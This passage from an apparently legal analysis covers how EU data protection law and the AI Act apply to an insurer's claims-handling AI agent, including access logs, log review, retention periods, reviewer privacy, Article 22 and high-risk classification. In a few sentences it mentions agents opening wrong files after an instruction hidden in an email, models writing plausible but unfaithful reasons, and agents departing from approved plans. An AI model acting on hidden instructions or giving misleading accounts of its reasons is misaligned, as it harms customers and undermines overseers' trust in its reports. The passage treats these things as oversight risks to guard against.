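
The other CJEU case began at Pankki S, a Finnish bank. A man who was both an employee and a customer learned that in late 2013 colleagues had consulted his customer data. In 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank explained that its internal auditors had been examining a possible conflict of interest, but it refused to name the employees.

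On 22 June 2023, in case C-579/21, the CJEU held that Article 15 GDPR entitles people to know the dates and purposes of consultations of their personal data. They are entitled to the names of employees who consulted the data on the controller's instructions only if they need those names to exercise their rights effectively, and the controller must take the employees' own rights into account. The court added that a controller may have to provide a copy of the log entries.

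An agent has no privacy to protect, so the insurer can identify the agent that opened a file. If a supplier runs the agent, the insurer probably has to name the supplier too, because the CJEU requires controllers to identify, on request, the actual recipients of a person's data.

Explaining why a record was opened may be harder. Suppose the wife with the psychotherapy claims asks who has looked at them. If the log links each access to a request, the insurer can tell her that its claims agent opened them on 3 March at 14:19 to answer a question about the joint policy. She may guess that her husband asked. The insurer has to consider his privacy before it tells her who asked, but it can't leave the access out of its answer. If the log contains only the agent's name and the time, the insurer can tell her that the agent opened her file, but not why.

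### Checking an agent's access

The Dutch hospitals had to look for staff who opened files out of curiosity. An agent may instead open the wrong file because of a misread name, a key that is too broad or an instruction hidden in an email, so the warning signs are different. An emergency procedure is also a weaker safeguard with an agent. A warning on the screen may deter a nurse, and she may lose her job if she gives a false reason, but a language model that has to give a reason will nearly always write a plausible one. The insurer should therefore send requests for wider access to a person.

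The insurer can also check access more easily than Haga, whose employees needed hours to find out whether a user had a reason to open a file. The insurer's agent works on numbered requests, so a simple program can compare the customer in each request with the customer whose file the agent opened. The agent opens about 10,000 customers' files a day. If 50 of them do not match the request, and a person needs six minutes to review each, the review takes five hours, less than one reviewer's day. Many mismatches will be harmless, such as a mother's request about her child.

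The comparison works only if the agent does not decide which customer a request belongs to. If the agent confuses two customers named Maria Jansen and writes the wrong customer number on the request, that number will match the file the agent opened, and the program will not flag the error. A separate system should get the customer number from the online account or from the policy number in the email. The program also can't detect whether the agent needed everything it opened. An agent that read a customer's psychotherapy claims to settle her physiotherapy refund would pass the test.

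For such cases the insurer could copy OLVG's scoring. It might give points when the agent opens health data for a request that is not about health, opens a file but does not use it, or opens the file of an insurer's employee. Suppose the agent opens 10,000 files in a day, ten of them wrongly. A random sample of 50 has about a 5 per cent chance of including any of the ten, while reviewing the 50 highest-scoring files would find five if half of the ten were among them. The random sample is still useful, because only it can be used to estimate how often the agent opens the wrong file, including in ways nobody thought to score.

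The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote in the OLVG decision that the intensity of log checks depends partly on how finely an organisation divides access rights. An insurer whose agent can open only one customer's file per request can reasonably check its logs less intensively than one whose agent can open every file. Limiting an agent's access thus reduces the work of producing evidence, and a regulator should take this into account before asking for more checks.

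### Fourteen million entries

At 80,000 actions a day, the insurer's log grows by about 14.6 million entries in six months. Storing them costs little, but reading one day's entries at five seconds each would take 111 hours, so programs have to do most of the reading.

The log is also a risk to the customers it is meant to protect. An entry recording that a customer's psychotherapy claims were opened reveals that she had psychotherapy, even if it contains nothing from the claims. At 200 health-related requests a day, the log would hold nearly 300,000 entries about them after six months. If it also kept the text of every document the agent read, the insurer would have a second claims archive, probably with weaker access rules than the first.

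In its guide on agents, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) wants traceable records of the information an agent processes, the sources it accesses and the services it uses, including inputs and outputs. It also recommends strict retention periods and a "no log" policy, which applies to components that several departments share. For example, one language model may serve the claims, personnel and legal departments. If the model's own log kept the text of every request, whoever maintained the model could read both an employee's sick note and a customer's invoice. The shared component should therefore record only where a request came from and what type it was. Each department can log the content separately, under its own rules.

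The insurer can also avoid copying most of the content. Its claims log could record that the agent opened version 2 of invoice 7731, and the invoice would stay in the archive. It needs the version number because somebody may later correct the file, and a reviewer would otherwise see a document that the agent never read. The AEPD wants different deletion periods for different categories of data. The insurer's might look like this:

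| Record | Content | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Shared language model | Time, department, type of request | 30 days |
| Ordinary requests | Request number, document versions opened, actions, results | 12 months |
| Consequential decisions | The same, plus the agent's proposal, the reviewer and her reasons | Until the customer can no longer challenge the decision |
| Daily totals | Files opened, mismatches, blocked attempts, without names | Five years |

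These periods are examples, and the insurer would have to justify its own. It could start with how long customers usually take to complain after a decision. If nearly all complaints arrive within nine months, keeping ordinary requests for twelve months leaves a margin, and keeping all of them for five years would be hard to defend. The claims archive must keep each document at least as long as the log refers to it, so that the document can still be found.

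Once the insurer has deleted the text of the model's inputs, nobody can reconstruct exactly what the model received. The insurer might keep the full text for refused operations and restrict who may open it. For a €240 refund, the document versions and the result should be enough.

### The reviewers' own data

A log that proves a handler spent nine minutes on the knee operation file also records how she works. At 62 files a day, six months of opening and closing times would cover more than 7,000 files and show her breaks, her slow afternoons and perhaps the weeks when she was ill or grieving. The insurer is the controller for these data too and needs a lawful basis to collect them. Article 88 GDPR allows member states to set more specific rules for employees' data, and in Germany and the Netherlands works councils generally have a say in systems that monitor staff.

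The AEPD lists supervising the employees who use an agent as one purpose of traceability, but warns that logs can amount to a profile of those employees. It suggests recording only what traceability and security require, replacing names with pseudonyms and setting expiry dates.

The insurer could follow this by giving each handler a number and having somebody outside the claims department keep the list of names. Managers would see weekly figures for the whole team. A rule could require that person to disclose a name when one number approves 20 decisions within ten minutes. On 3 March, with an approval every 2.4 seconds, the handler would have reached that threshold after 48 seconds, and the insurer would not have needed keystroke records or screenshots to detect it. She could then say whether she had studied the files earlier that afternoon.

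A log that identifies reviewers by number instead of name is still personal data, since the insurer can look up the names. The insurer must also be able to name a reviewer if the regulator formally demands it. But it can rule out using review times to decide pay, promotion or dismissal. If handlers know that a slow file will lose them a bonus, they will hurry their reviews, however accurate the log is. A written rule against such use also meets the Dutch authority's concern that staff who feel watched may stop questioning the algorithm.

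Tests with planted errors need similar care. The insurer can tell its handlers that it runs these tests, but not when, and report the results for the team. Twenty errors provide little evidence about any one handler, so the insurer loses hardly any evidence by not ranking individuals.

### Small firms and suppliers' logs

A broker with twelve employees might have an agent that handles 60 requests a day, three of which end in a consequential decision. At eight actions per request, the agent makes 480 log entries a day, or about 88,000 in six months. The owner could read the files behind all three decisions herself and review every file opening that doesn't match a request. She could not estimate a catch rate from three decisions a day, and she has nobody to build a scoring system. If a regulator asked her for the insurer's statistics, she would spend a lot to produce worthless numbers. A complete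 record of every decision would be cheap and more informative.

Article 32 allows controllers to take cost into account, along with the risk to people. A small firm that handles medical claims would still need stricter checks than a large one that handles delivery addresses. Haga's complaint about labour failed, but Haga is a hospital with 158,000 outpatient visits, so its case doesn't show what a broker can afford.

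The broker's bigger difficulty is that she buys a standard product and can't choose what it logs or how long the supplier keeps the entries. Under Article 28(3)(h) GDPR, a processor must give the controller all information needed to show that it meets its obligations, and must allow audits. These rights help only while the information exists. Before she signs, the broker should check which fields the log contains and whether she can export it every night. A supplier that stores nothing may be good for privacy, but then she has to keep the record herself. Regulators could spare thousands of small firms this work by questioning the few suppliers that serve them.

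Suppliers may refuse to hand over logs by claiming they contain trade secrets. This is rarely convincing for access records, because the time at which an agent opened an invoice doesn't reveal how the product works. It is more plausible for model instructions or fraud-check thresholds. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the CJEU held that a controller that relies on trade secrets to refuse a person's request must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. An insurer can therefore give its fraud threshold to the regulator without including it in a letter to the customer.

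Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has encountered a similar concern. It gives the example that criminals might evade an AI fraud-detection system if they learn that it exists or how it works (ITPro, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). The DPC still insists that controllers inform people before processing their data, and that being open later does not make up for failing to do so.

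### Supervision so far

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the DPC sees more new AI products than most authorities. On 24 September 2026 it published a report on about 180 AI products and services that it had discussed with companies between 2021 and 2025. According to Legal 500's *DPC AI Insights Report* (2026), companies come to these talks voluntarily, ideally at least eight weeks before launch, and show the DPC their risk assessments. The DPC can then make non-binding recommendations, and did so for 59 per cent of the AI products that launched in the EU in 2024 and 2025.

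Nine launches were late or never happened after such talks, and the DPC says that 95 per cent went ahead without delay. The 95 per cent figure doesn't measure compliance with the law. The DPC never approves a product or states that it complies with the GDPR, so a supplier cannot offer the insurer its talks with the DPC as proof of compliance. If a company ignores serious concerns, the DPC can open a formal inquiry or ask the High Court to stop the processing.

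Agents are a small part of this work. The DPC had dealt with five companies about launching agents in the EU and had made recommendations on a number of them, but ITPro quotes it as saying that common themes were "not yet clear", apart from a continuing lack of transparency about how the AI uses personal data and affects people's rights. Even if the DPC published its recommendations, they might not fit the insurer's case, because the insurer would be using an agent on its customers' files rather than launching one.

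The DPC's approach after launch is closer to what a regulator could ask of an insurer. It has required companies that create and deploy language models to collect live data on how well the models and their safeguards work and how people react, and then to revise their original risk assessments. According to Legal 500, some companies now use the resulting reports as evidence of compliance. The insurer could do the same after three months, comparing the mismatches, overrides and complaints it expected with those it found, which would at least show whether anyone had checked for them.

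No data protection authority appears to have published a decision fining an organisation over the human oversight of an AI agent. Software vendors' blogs reported large fines of this kind in March 2026, but these posts are not evidence of the fines, so they are not a sound basis for estimating what poor oversight costs. A real fine can be checked against the authority's decision. For the Haga fine, Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, links to the authority's own publication and notes the later reduction.

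An authority could already fine the insurer under Article 32 for neglecting its agent's logs. It could ask the insurer, as Haga was asked, how its checks would find files that the agent should not have opened.

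## Questions EU law leaves open

A regulator that fines the insurer for leaving its agent's logs unread can cite the cases of the two Dutch hospitals, but for many other questions about agents it has no precedent and hardly any legal text. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, note that the AI Act does not define "agent". They think legislators left the definition out deliberately, so that the Act would cover AI systems whatever their architecture. The GDPR dates from 2016, before companies had agents of this kind. Both laws apply to the insurer's agent, but the insurer's lawyers have to work out which of the agent's eight actions is the decision, how much a handler's approval covers and which authority may ask for the proof.

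### Steps that come before the decision

Suppose the agent marks a €12,000 burglary claim as suspicious and a handler then refuses it. Article 22 GDPR restricts a "decision" based solely on automated processing, but the GDPR does not define "decision". If the mark is such a decision, the insurer needs an exception under Article 22(2) before its agent may mark claims as suspicious. If only the refusal counts, a genuine review by the handler is enough to keep the refusal outside Article 22.

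On a narrow reading, the mark only prepares a decision. SCHUFA made that argument about its credit score and lost, though in that case one company produced the score and another refused the loan. The Dutch authority comes close to the narrow reading when it accepts automatic selection for closer inspection, as long as nothing happens to the person until someone has meaningfully assessed the case. CIANum and the French authority read the SCHUFA judgment more broadly and ask whether the human reviewer really influenced the outcome.

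In practice, the two readings differ less than they seem to. Neither helps the insurer if the mark also delays the payment. They lead to different results when the mark changes nothing for the customer but influences the handler's view of her.

The insurer could measure that influence. Over a few months, it could take 400 marked claims and hide the mark from handlers in a randomly chosen half. If handlers refuse 190 of the 200 claims with a visible mark and 180 of the 200 without one, the mark mostly predicts what a careful reader would find. If they refuse 190 with the mark and only 60 without it, about two thirds of the refusals of visibly marked claims depend on the mark, and the insurer could hardly deny that its handlers "draw strongly" on it. No court has prescribed such a test, and the insurer would pay some fraudulent claims while it ran. But a regulator would learn more from it than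 from the percentage of proposals that handlers accept.

The agent's choice of records is harder to classify. If it opens the customer's earlier claims but not the surgeon's second report, it may settle the outcome without proposing anything. Still, a court is unlikely to treat each such choice as a separate decision, because it affects the customer only through the refusal that follows. It is more natural to ask whether the handler's review was genuine. The 2018 guidelines expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data, and a handler who sees only what the agent selected has not done so. The insurer can reduce the problem by listing the unopened documents next to the opened ones on the handler's screen.

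A CJEU ruling in a case with one company and one customer would settle most of this, but a national court has to refer one first. The data protection authorities could also revise their 2018 guidelines. Until then, the insurer would be prudent to treat a step as consequential if it keeps money from the customer for weeks or decides whether a person ever looks at her claim.

### One approval for a whole plan

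Some agents write out a plan before they start, so a handler could approve the plan once and leave the agent to carry it out. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act mentions this arrangement.

People may engage more when they approve an agent's whole plan than when they approve each action. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans they saw but only 3 per cent of individual requests, although plans may simply deserve rejection more often. The Spanish authority's advice to place approval points at irreversible actions counts against this approach. A person may also approve a harmless-looking list of steps without knowing what the agent will find at the first one, as could happen in Kaptein and colleagues' example of a database query followed by an email.

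The answer probably depends on whether the plan already contains the outcome. Compare these two plans:

- Check the treatment date on claim 48213, and refuse the claim if the treatment began before the policy.
- Refuse claim 48213, because the invoice gives 12 January as the treatment date and the policy began on 1 February, and send the attached letter to the address on file.

A handler who approves the plan to check the date has approved a rule. Somebody approves the rules of every automated system before its launch, so if that were enough, no decision would be solely automated and Article 22 would have no purpose. The handler decides the case by looking at the invoice and then approving the refusal, with its reason and letter. For the 500 consequential decisions, the insurer should therefore ask for approval after the agent has gathered the facts.

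Even then, the agent may depart from the plan the handler approved. If each of eight actions has an independent 1 per cent chance of differing from the plan, the chance that at least one differs is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 per cent. At 500 decisions a day, about 39 would include a departure from the plan. With a 0.1 per cent chance per action, about four would. The payment and letter tools should therefore compare each action with the approved plan and send the case back if the recipient, amount or reason has changed. The log has to link every action to the version of the plan that the handler approved.

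Article 22 doesn't apply to most of the other 9,500 requests, so a team leader might approve one plan for all refunds below €250. That approval would count as an organisational measure, like a spending limit, and the insurer should not tell a regulator that someone reviewed each refund.

Guidance on agents from the data protection authorities would settle the point fastest. The ICO's coming guidance may address it but will not bind anyone in the EU.

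### When an agent becomes high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act covers systems intended for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Nannini and colleagues describe a broader high-risk category in a table of nine types of agent. They place a customer-service agent, which looks up orders and processes refunds, under the Act's transparency rules and the GDPR, but call it high-risk if an organisation integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. Refusing a claim is an insurance decision, so on their wording the insurer's agent would be high-risk.

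Annex III doesn't support that, because an agent that refuses a claim neither assesses a future risk nor sets a price. The table is shorthand, and elsewhere Nannini and colleagues say that the rules that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. Even so, the insurer's agent could move from claims into pricing without anyone planning it. Suppose the agent notes "probable chronic back condition" in a customer's record after settling her physiotherapy refunds, and the department that sets premiums reads the note at renewal. Or suppose a customer asks the agent what health cover would cost her. If the agent passes her age to a fixed tariff and reads out the result, the tariff sets the price, but if the agent chooses which illnesses to ask about and offers a discount based on her answers, it is pricing.

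Another entry in Annex III, which may matter more to health insurers, covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare. A statutory health fund that used the same agent to refuse the same knee operation would probably be operating a high-risk system. In the Netherlands, private insurers provide the compulsory basic health cover, and it is debatable whether they do so on behalf of a public authority.

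Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals. A program that copies medical questionnaires into a table might qualify, but an agent that ranks applicants by their likely health costs would not. Providers assess for themselves whether a system qualifies and must document the assessment. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to drop the registration requirement for exempted systems. According to Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities warned that this would tempt providers to claim the exemption without good reason.

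General-purpose agents add another difficulty, because whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An office agent is not high-risk merely because it could price health insurance if asked. But under Article 25, a firm that changes the intended purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider.

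That leaves room for dispute over configuration. Suppose the supplier advertises its agent "for every business process", and the insurer writes instructions for it and connects it to the pricing tool. The insurer could argue that the advertisement already included pricing, so the supplier remains the provider. The supplier could answer that it sold a general tool and the insurer gave it a new purpose. A third view is that the insurer built a new system from a model, instructions and several tools, and put it into service for its own use under its own name, which would make it a provider under the basic definition. The consequences are far milder when the insurer writes instructions for a claims agent that stays outside Annex III, whoever counts as the provider.

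If the insurer is the provider of a pricing agent, it will need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, which for this use it carries out itself. Article 25 requires the original supplier to cooperate and share information, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the supplier's terms could therefore leave the insurer to document an agent whose inner workings it can't examine. An insurer that plans to move into pricing should settle the supplier's duty to cooperate in the contract before it connects the tool.

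The agent may also change after launch, as it collects memories or receives a new model. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Their argument is legal and they report no measurements of drift, so it is hard to know how many agents it would exclude. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The insurer's table of settings already covers much of this, but not the people affected.

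Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. An example about insurance claims would help the insurer a good deal, although guidelines don't bind courts. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues reported that the AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, had published nothing specific to agents as of early 2026. They also reported that an official help page described its own remarks on agents as "only preliminary". The July 2026 reform postponed the high-risk duties but left the classification unchanged, according to a law firm's article published by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York.

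### Whether proof under one law counts under the other

If the insurer's agent did set health premiums, the insurer would have to satisfy both Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, and Article 22 GDPR. It would want to prove compliance with both using one file.

Lazcoz and de Hert's view of human intervention as a part of governance lends some support to the idea that the same human oversight could satisfy both the AI Act and the GDPR, whereas Baum and Laux's distinction between approvers and overseers counts against it. The wording of the AI Act also counts against it, because Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected and, under the preamble, people keep their rights concerning solely automated decisions. An insurer that fully complied with Article 14 of the AI Act could therefore still breach Article 22 of the GDPR if no person took part in setting a customer's premium. Conversely,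 an underwriter who carefully examined every premium might satisfy Article 22 without being able to stop the agent or notice that it overcharges one region.

Much of the evidence is useful for both, though:

| Evidence | Article 14 AI Act | Article 22 GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A drill in which an operator stops the agent | Strong | Weak, because it concerns no particular decision |
| Proof that a reviewer can change the proposal | Strong | Strong, because it shows her authority |
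| Training on the agent's known mistakes | Useful | Useful, because it shows her competence |
| The documents she opened and her reasons | Useful as a sample | Strong for that customer |
| The team's catch rate for seeded errors | Strong | Useful as background |

The insurer also has to avoid contradicting itself. It might argue that the high-risk rules don't apply because its agent only does preparatory work and doesn't materially influence the premium, and that Article 22 doesn't apply because an underwriter decides. Both claims can be true, but a log showing that underwriters accept nearly every proposal within seconds would cast doubt on both. The two tests still differ. If an underwriter reads the file for ten minutes and gives real weight to the agent's proposal, the decision may fall outside Article 22 even though the agent has materially influenced it.

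Technical standards could make compliance with Article 14 easier to prove. Once the EU has published the reference of a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The presumption doesn't extend to the GDPR. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14. Nannini and colleagues describe it as a working draft that had not gone to public enquiry in early 2026, while a separate draft on quality management had completed that stage in January. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were then aiming to finish by the fourth quarter of 2026, and had decided that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a positive vote.

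The draft text was still confidential. Nannini and colleagues infer from the law, not from the draft, that any standard for Article 14 has to deal with systems that take several steps without asking. They also cite a study in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

The Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) were preparing joint guidelines, which are a more promising source on how the two laws relate. The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities and the EDPS. In early 2026 Mondaq reported that the guidelines were due later that year. The insurer would benefit most from an example showing which oversight records an authority would accept under both laws.

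### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects. The new text would instead list the cases in which organisations may take such decisions. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

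This would make it easier for the insurer to argue that it needs to automate refusals, because it would no longer count against the insurer that a handler could do the work. At least 300 of its 500 consequential decisions a day involve no health data. Letting the agent make those 300 alone would save 30 hours of review a day. If one customer in ten asked for a person to reconsider, those requests would take three hours. The other 200 decisions would still need a handler or explicit consent, because the limits in Article 22(4) on special-category data would remain.

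The EDPB and the EDPS responded on 10 February 2026 in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026*. They recalled that in SCHUFA the CJEU had interpreted Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. They feared that a list of permitted cases would lead to too broad an interpretation, and proposed wording that forbids solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. They also wanted the preamble to state that people can still invoke Article 22 as a right.

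The two bodies welcomed the aim of the change to the contract exception. They understood the Commission to mean only that an automated decision should not be ruled out just because a human could in theory make it. But they found it confusing to require that an automated decision be necessary and then disregard the alternatives, and they wanted to move the added phrase from the article to the preamble. In their version, an automated decision would be necessary only if the controller had no equally effective and less intrusive means, "automated or not". The Commission's draft preamble mentions a choice only between several automated solutions.

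Those last few words matter to the insurer. Under the Commission's draft, the insurer would compare one automated process with another. Under the version the EDPB and EDPS want, it would also have to compare the agent with its handlers, and it could get the evidence by having both decide the same 400 settled claims. If the handlers did as well as the agent, the insurer would have trouble calling automation necessary, unless speed counts as part of effectiveness. The joint opinion doesn't say whether it does.

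In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the change. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed this. Its later article, *The Digital Omnibus*, called Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards. BSA, which represents software companies, complained that the Council's drafts deleted key Commission proposals and so rolled back the simplification of the GDPR, though its complaint doesn't single out Article 22.

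On 11 June the Council's presidency listed the GDPR changes in its compromise, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The list has no entry on automated decisions, but the compromise would extend Article 25, the duty of data protection by design and by default, to processors. A supplier that handles customers' data for the insurer would then have to build in limits of its own. On 22 June the presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a draft mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would amend fourteen articles of the GDPR.

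The member states agreed their position in the Council of the EU on 21 October. A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin covers personal data, excessive requests, data breaches and AI development, and mentions no change to Article 22. The summary may leave things out, so the text to rely on is the negotiating mandate itself, document 14756/26, which Lexie White of the IAPP links to in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

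According to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, the European Parliament had no position on 25 October, and the talks were still waiting for one on 24 November, according to a law firm's note of that date. The proposal had not become law going into December 2026, so the present Article 22 applies in full. In March the EU's heads of state and government called for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of the year, which looks out of reach for this one. Parliament may yet revive the Commission's wording, but an insurer that dismissed its handlers in anticipation would be taking a considerable risk.

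### What a customer can have explained to her

In the leading case on explanations, a mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 15(1)(h) GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and an Austrian court asked the CJEU what that meant.

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held in case C-203/22 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

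For the refused knee operation, that might read as follows:

*Our system compared the treatment date on your invoice, 12 January, with the start of your policy, 1 February, and proposed to refuse your claim. Had the treatment taken place on or after 1 February, it would have proposed to pay.*

A customer can check this against her own papers. The word "actually" is difficult for the insurer because the reasons an agent writes down may not be what produced the result. The insurer should therefore test the second sentence before sending such a letter, by running the claim again with a later date.

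EU law is less clear about who may demand such an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) grants a right to one "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers. Read strictly, this gives a customer no right to an explanation if a handler genuinely made the decision. A more generous reading relies on "at least" to extend the right to decisions in which automated profiling played a large part. Awkwardly, the strict reading means that the better the insurer's human review is, the less its customers can learn about the agent.

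Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, even if a human makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Because the right depends on the high-risk classification, an insurer's customers probably can't use it before December 2027.

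| What happened | Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses a claim without genuine review | Applies | Does not apply, as claims handling is not in Annex III |
| A handler genuinely decides on the agent's proposal | Disputed | Does not apply, for the same reason |
| The agent alone sets a health premium | Applies | Only for what the GDPR does not already give |
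| An underwriter genuinely decides on the agent's proposed health premium | Disputed | Applies |

The customer whose operation a careful handler refused is therefore in the weakest position of the four, but she has some remedies. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. By the same logic, the agent's written proposal to refuse her claim is probably her personal data, and she can ask for a copy. The copy would show her what the agent proposed, though not necessarily why. The insurer could give every refused customer the two-sentence explanation, which takes little work if its system already records the facts that mattered.

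The Digital Omnibus could affect this right too, because the explanation is part of the right of access. The Commission proposed letting controllers treat a request as abusive if the person pursues aims other than data protection. The EDPB and EDPS objected that the CJEU already allows people to use access for other purposes without giving reasons. That protects a customer who wants her file to sue the insurer over the operation. The Council's version, as Lewis Silkin describes it, depends on whether the controller can demonstrate "an abusive intention", such as when somebody sends a run of near-identical requests only to harm the controller. The presidency's June note also declined to let controllers refuse on mere "reasonable grounds to believe". Under present law or the Council's text, the insurer would have to answer her.

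A national court could ask the Court of Justice to settle the meaning of "at least in those cases" by referring a case in which a person reviewed the automated proposal. The insurer's refusals would be good cases to refer.

### Which authority may ask for which records

For its claims agent, the insurer deals with the data protection authority and, under existing insurance law, with its insurance supervisor. If it uses an agent to price health cover after December 2027, regulators will also have powers under the AI Act. Unless the member state chooses another authority, Article 74 makes the national financial supervisor responsible for checking that high-risk systems comply with the Act when financial institutions use them in direct connection with their financial services. The insurer's usual supervisor would therefore also be its market surveillance authority under the Act.

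The market surveillance authority may obtain the provider's documentation and the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as its tasks require. It may see the source code only on a reasoned request, when it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. Article 77, as adopted in 2024, gives authorities that protect fundamental rights access to any documentation created or maintained under the AI Act, where they need it for their work. The preamble counts data protection authorities among them. A data protection authority must tell the market surveillance authority about its request. If the documents don't settle whether a breach occurred, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

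If the log of 3 March contains customers' data, the data protection authority can demand it under Article 58 GDPR, whichever law made the insurer keep it. One could argue that the authority must instead use Article 77 of the AI Act for any record that Act requires, because the more specific rule takes precedence. This is unconvincing, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected and its preamble expressly preserves these authorities' powers.

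Article 77 of the AI Act matters when the supplier is neither controller nor processor. Suppose the insurer runs the supplier's pricing agent on its own servers, and the supplier never sees a customer's record. An order for information under the GDPR would not reach the supplier, because such orders are addressed to controllers and processors. The insurer can hand over only what it has, which may be a manual. The data protection authority could use the AI Act to obtain the supplier's test results, such as how often the agent misreads medical letters.

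The route for such requests has been under revision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to how fundamental rights authorities and market surveillance authorities cooperate, and Mondaq reports that the EDPB and the EDPS supported the aim but asked for clearer roles. It matters whether a data protection authority can write to the supplier directly or has to go through the financial supervisor. Going through the supervisor would spare the supplier duplicate requests, but it could also delay the data protection authority, and the AI Act only requires logs to be kept for six months. An authority that expects delay should first order the insurer to preserve the relevant log entries. When the high-risk duties begin, both authorities will need to work from the amended text of Article 77 rather than the 2024 version.

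The authorities may also disagree about retention: the financial supervisor might want five years of logs, while the data protection authority considers twelve months sufficient. The insurer can justify keeping records to the data protection authority if a statute requires them, but not if the supervisor has only an informal preference. It should therefore ask the supervisor for the legal basis in writing and keep only the fields that the legal basis covers.

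If both authorities examine the same decisions, they may disagree about whether a person genuinely made them. The CJEU dealt with a similar overlap in July 2023, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, after Germany's competition authority assessed Meta's compliance with the GDPR. The court allowed this where the competition case required it, but said the authority must consult the data protection authorities and not depart from their decisions. A financial supervisor would probably have to do the same before finding that an insurer's review breached Article 22. However, the judgment concerned competition law, and the AI Act has no procedure for exactly this kind of dispute.
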